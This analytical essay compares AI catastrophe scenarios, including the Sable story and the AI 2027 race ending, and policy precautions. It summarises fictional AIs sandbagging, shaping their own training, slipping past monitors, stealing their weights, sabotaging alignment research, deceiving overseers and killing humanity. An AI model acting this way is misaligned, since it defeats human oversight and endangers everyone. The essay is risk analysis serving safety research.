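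Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that feedback only makes things worse in their accounts, whereas real societies also push back through protest movements, hostile politicians and people who refuse to use a technology. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

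Jedlička also thinks people will react both to what AI does and to what they expect from it. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing and all withdraw their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. The path might then branch or reverse.

The criticism is partly unfair. *Gradual Disempowerment* does address why people would not organise to stop the process, arguing that companies would use their wealth against anyone who tried and that automated police could prevent effective protest. But it says little about when resistance might succeed, and Jedlička is right that this omission makes a smooth decline look more certain than it is. His alternative is not especially comforting, since a government frightened of unrest might automate its police sooner.

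### Measuring how much people have handed over

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track the loss of human influence while people can still change its course. They suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They would also measure how much popular content people still create and how complicated new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them.

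The amount of work AI does can be a misleading measure of its influence. One bank might use AI to write 90% of its letters while its staff decide every loan. Another might have staff write all its letters but let an AI decide who gets a loan. The second bank has handed over more power, even though it has automated less of its work. A rising share of AI-written text or computer code is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about who is in control.

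*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines influence more closely by studying how people use language models in practice. Its term "situational disempowerment" includes cases where the work a person produces with an AI no longer reflects human values. The paper also adds a stage that *Gradual Disempowerment* largely passes over. Before people have to compete with independent AI systems, they will probably have to compete with other people who use AI. If people using AI work faster but express human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it.

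Such a study can find harmful patterns in conversations, but it cannot show how much an employer or a government still needs the people in them. In a count of delegated decisions, a person who lets an AI plan every meal might look similar to a minister who lets one choose the country's judges, even though the minister has given up far more.

How much people have delegated to AI also doesn't show whether they could take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat people's current influence and the chance that they have permanently lost it as separate quantities. A country might use AI for most of its administration but keep enough trained officials to replace it, while another might use much less AI but have already dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work. A ministry could test this directly by overruling its AI system on a real decision and seeing whether it can carry out its own choice.

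## How sudden the main scenarios are

A ministry that can still overrule its AI system has time to change course. Accounts of AI catastrophe differ greatly in how much time people would have and whether they would know it was running out. Two of the best-known accounts are stories with specific dates in which a misaligned AI ends up killing everyone. They help test the argument from agelessness because each explains why the AI acts when it does.

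### An AI with rivals

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's developer, Galvanic, runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 processors to see whether it can solve famous maths problems. Within an hour, Sable's thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring software no longer reliably recognises thoughts of escape. Sable works out that it could achieve more without its restrictions. It solves a few modest problems but holds back a proof that would attract too much attention. It also repeats certain thoughts so that Galvanic's next round of training will build them into later versions.

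Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies of Sable start working together, steal the model's weights and run them on 2,000 processors that nobody is monitoring. For about five months they gather money, human helpers and access to laboratories. Sable does not try to kill everyone yet because it still needs people to keep the data centres running, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains. It also avoids making itself much more intelligent because it doesn't yet know how to do so without changing its goals.

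Other AI projects then force Sable to act. It sabotages rival companies, but it cannot reach some military laboratories whose computers are not connected to outside networks. It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives people cancer about a month later. People devote every available processor to Sable-mini, a smaller version that designs individual cures, and they accept automation everywhere to make up for lost workers. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died, and a year later the cancers return.

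Three years after the overnight run, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely. It rapidly becomes superintelligent, and after about a week of experiments it can build microscopic factories that might double in number every hour. At that rate, one gram of them would grow to outweigh all the people on Earth in about two days. The remaining people die because the AI kills them or because its industry boils the oceans.

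Sable's timing fits the earlier calculation of the best moment to attack. It waits while its chances are improving quickly, and acts when a possible rival makes further delay too dangerous. The superintelligence at the end acts immediately, and a simple explanation is that it has nothing left to gain by waiting. It also acts partly because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, but that loss is tiny.

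Yudkowsky and Soares present only the story's ending as a prediction, not its dates. They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They find it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence almost immediately, which would have shortened the story by nearly three years.

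Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects to the new technique that makes Sable much more capable when it runs on more processors. He thinks it replaces a world of many slowly improving AIs with one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous, and that the book does too little to justify the change. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video version that drops the technique and makes Sable more like a scaled-up present-day model. This makes it easier to believe that an AI could escape without a technical breakthrough, but it doesn't answer Alexander's point about competition, because Sable would have rivals from the start in a world full of similar systems.

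### An AI that waits until it is safe

Alexander also helped write *AI 2027* (2025), in which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues describe a race between the fictional American company OpenBrain and a Chinese competitor. The scenario has two endings, and in the "race" ending AI kills humanity.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4 by September 2027, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Its training has rewarded success more reliably than honesty, and its goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid losing power. Individual copies do not resist being switched off, but the group tries to preserve itself. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor.

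Tests then show that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings makes it better at some alignment research, which suggests that it has been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using it, but the Chinese company is only two months behind. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

In November, Agent-4 produces Agent-5 and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so being replaced by a newer model no longer threatens Agent-4's interests. By December, senior officials are coming to rely on Agent-5's advice. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it stays helpful because people could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

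During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that it needs new weapons to match China's, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. By the end of the year, automated factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the two AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces both of them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves their goals instead of people's. It has no rival and becomes more certain of winning as it gains power, so it waits. By mid-2030 it wants the land that people occupy. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons that cause no symptoms until it triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours.

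That wait is much longer in the AI's own thinking time than in calendar time. In the first half of 2028, a century passes within the Agent-5 collective. At that rate, the two and a half years between December 2027 and the attack would be five centuries. An AI that discounted the future by its own thinking time would strongly prefer not to wait that long, so the plot makes sense only if the AI discounts very little or discounts by calendar time.

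*My response to AI 2027* (2025) also questions the ending, arguing that if technology advances as fast as the story assumes, people should have much better defences by 2030 too, so a biological attack would be far from certain to kill everyone. This objection is strong if some powerful AI systems still work for people, but in the race ending none do, because Consensus-1 has replaced both countries' leading systems. The objection therefore bears mostly on whether one group of AIs could gain that much control.

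In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their forecast saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. By then Kokotajlo was arguing that such AI could arrive by 2029. Even in the original forecast, they thought the changes they had placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from a few months to five years.

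*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, changes the competition by giving OpenBrain two strong American rivals only one month behind, because several real companies seemed close to the lead at the start of 2026. This change matters more to the question of haste than a two-year delay. A delay would move the whole sequence back, but close rivals could give a misaligned AI the same reason to act early that Sable had.

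### When it becomes too late

The month in which people lose control in *AI 2027* is what Kokotajlo calls a point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the risk. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still in confinement, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon build and release their own. An AI may take years to conquer the world after that, but nobody can prevent it. In another example, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow their development.

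Kokotajlo adds that influence may fade over several years instead of disappearing in a day. Suppose people's best effort now would have an 80% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each year of delay halves that chance. It would fall to 5% after four years and below 1% after a little more than six. If the catastrophe came in the tenth year, no event would have marked the date when it became too late to prevent it. That date would also depend on how small a chance we consider hopeless.

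It also depends on who is trying to intervene. Two members of OpenBrain's committee could have reversed the October vote by changing sides, when most of the public had only just heard of Agent-4. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return for Sable at Galvanic's decision to continue despite warning signs, which comes about three years before the end. For some months after its escape, Sable still depends on people and worries about competitors, so a well-informed world might have been able to stop it, but nobody outside knows there is anything to stop.

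The table compares both stories with Yampolskiy's patient AI, Kasirzadeh's accumulated collapse and gradual disempowerment. A "hostile intention" means the aim of overpowering people, with or without ill will. Several entries in the last three rows are inferences, because those accounts are less specific about dates.

| Scenario | Does it need a hostile intention? | Does it need time pressure? | How long is the build-up? | How abrupt is the visible harm? | When is the point of no return? |
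|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Yes | Rival AIs supply it in this story | About 5 months before the virus, 3 years before superintelligence | A long pandemic, then a rapid end | When Galvanic ignores the warning signs |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes | Not for the AI, but fear of China hurries people | Nearly 3 years | Most people die within hours | Around the end of 2027 |
| Patient AI | Yes | No | Decades | Possibly very abrupt | When people can no longer manage without the AI |
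| Accumulated collapse | No | No | Years or decades | Smaller harms, then a fast collapse | When society can't recover from the next serious shock |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Not for the AI, but competition hurries companies and governments | Years or decades | There may be no abrupt harm | When people can't take back what they have delegated |

The length of the build-up is a poor guide to how abrupt the harm will be. In an accumulated collapse, institutions may weaken for fifteen years before one cyberattack brings them down. The catastrophe would look sudden to anyone who saw only the final week, but the years of weakening would be the reason the hospitals never reopened.

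Of the scenarios that clearly date both the loss of control and the attack, *AI 2027* has the longest gap between them, at two and a half years. In early 2030, most diseases are curable and poverty is gone, but people die a few months later. A government that began emergency planning only when the attack came would be too late to prevent the loss of control. The first sign of mass death would also be a bad time to start planning in the Sable scenario, since by then people are handing over even more computing power in search of a cure.

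These scenarios can also overlap. In *AI 2027*, most of 2028 and 2029 looks much like gradual disempowerment. People who have lost their jobs get generous payments, and politicians nearly always accept an AI's recommendations. If the AI Consensus-1 had not wanted people's land, humans might have gone on living comfortably without any say in the future.

### What people would notice

A long quiet period is consistent with both a harmless AI and a patient hostile one. Suppose we start with an 80% chance that AI is harmless, a 10% chance that it is hostile and patient, and a 10% chance that it is hostile and impatient. The patient kind never reveals its hostility during the quiet period, while the impatient kind has a 50% chance of doing so each year. After five quiet years, the chance that AI is harmless rises to 89%, the chance that it is hostile and impatient falls to 0.3%, and the chance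 that it is hostile and patient rises slightly, to 11%. This is reassuring overall, since the total chance of hostility has fallen from 20% to about 11%, but more quiet years would reduce it very little because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the patient kind.

Training might even produce patient AI systems. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a scenario in which AI systems steal money to achieve their assigned goals. Their developers penalise every theft they discover, and discovered thefts become rarer. This could mean that the systems have learned not to steal, or that they have learned to steal only when nobody will ever find out. The second lesson would encourage them to plan further ahead, because people could uncover and penalise a theft years later. Cold Takes compares systems that hide their thefts to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who hid his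 drug use so well that he seemed unusually clean.

Prosperity is also ambiguous evidence of alignment. Rising incomes and new medicines would be good evidence that AI was capable, but they would be as consistent with the middle of *AI 2027*, Yampolskiy's patient AI and the early stages of gradual disempowerment as with a well-aligned AI. In *AI 2027*, trust in the AI grows with every week that passes without treachery, and people who warned of disaster are ridiculed.

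Evidence from inside an AI system would be more informative. If a model does better at safety research after researchers disrupt its thinking, or if monitoring tools repeatedly detect plans to deceive, the model is more likely to be hostile. But OpenBrain's tools also produce false alarms, which makes it easy for managers to dismiss the real ones. Accumulated collapse and gradual disempowerment could happen even if every such test correctly found nothing wrong.

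The pattern of progress could help show which of the two dated stories is more likely. A huge jump in ability during a single run, with no competitor close behind, would make Sable's story more believable. Several companies improving at a similar pace would support the newer version of *AI 2027*. Stolen weights, large amounts of unexplained computing and corrupted training runs at rival companies could be signs that an AI like Sable had already escaped, although human spies could leave much the same traces.

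Slower recovery from ordinary failures would point towards accumulated collapse. If officials could no longer overrule their AI systems, that would be evidence of either gradual disempowerment or a patient AI. Researchers could not distinguish these two by measuring dependence, because people hand over work for convenience in both, so they would have to find out what the AI was trying to do.

### Precautions that work against each other

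Testing before release is most useful when a hostile AI is still confined and not yet good enough to fool its testers. But in both scenarios that give dates, the danger begins before the public can use the model. Sable starts plotting during an internal run. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it takes this to mean only external deployment, so the institute learns nothing about the systems the company uses internally. Tests would need to come before large training runs and internal use as well as before release. A developer would also have to stop after a bad result, which OpenBrain's committee refused to do.

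Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that tests would be enough. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that they gave the fictional company AI supervisors and traps for misbehaving models to show how an AI might get past them. The story illustrates a weakness that developers could look for, such as a monitor that works only while a model keeps thinking in a familiar way, but it can't prove that real safeguards would fail.

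They propose an international ban. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, leading countries would sign a treaty to halt further AI progress, inspect large collections of processors and prohibit research that makes training cheaper. People without a licence might be allowed fewer than ten processors. Governments would enforce the treaty for decades, with military strikes on data centres if necessary. The ban would most directly address Sable's story and *AI 2027*, because both depend on somebody building a more powerful system. It would do much less about harms from AI that companies already use.

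The time gained by a ban would also have to be used well. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that governments could require laboratories to check that they are not making dangerous DNA and could greatly improve internet security. These measures would help against Sable and against the criminals and accidents in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also want more time, and Lawfare describes their *AI 2040: Plan A* as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

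In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside overseers. A single project has fewer rivals to race and is easier to inspect because there are fewer data centres to watch. But it also gives whoever controls it enormous power, and one faulty model could affect everyone who relies on it. Resilience to accumulated harms might require several independent systems, and people worried about disempowerment would want power spread more widely. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not endorse all the choices in this ending and say their own recommendations would be quite different.

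Security can conflict with oversight in a similar way. OpenBrain requires security clearances to protect its models from Chinese spies, and it uses the clearance process to push out employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to outsiders. Tighter security could stop a model from escaping or a rival from stealing it, but it could also leave nobody independent to question the company's judgement. Outside inspectors with their own clearances would reduce this conflict if the company could not choose or dismiss them.

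The hardest conflict is between using AI for protection and avoiding dependence on it. *My response to AI 2027* is probably right that advanced technology could make people much harder to kill. But in Sable's story, people fight the plague by giving nearly all the world's computing power to the AI that caused it. Refusing AI's help in a real pandemic could lead to millions of deaths, so a rule against dependence would probably fail when it mattered most. It would be more realistic to stockpile protective equipment beforehand and keep laboratories that can design and make vaccines without AI, even if they are slower and sit idle in most years.
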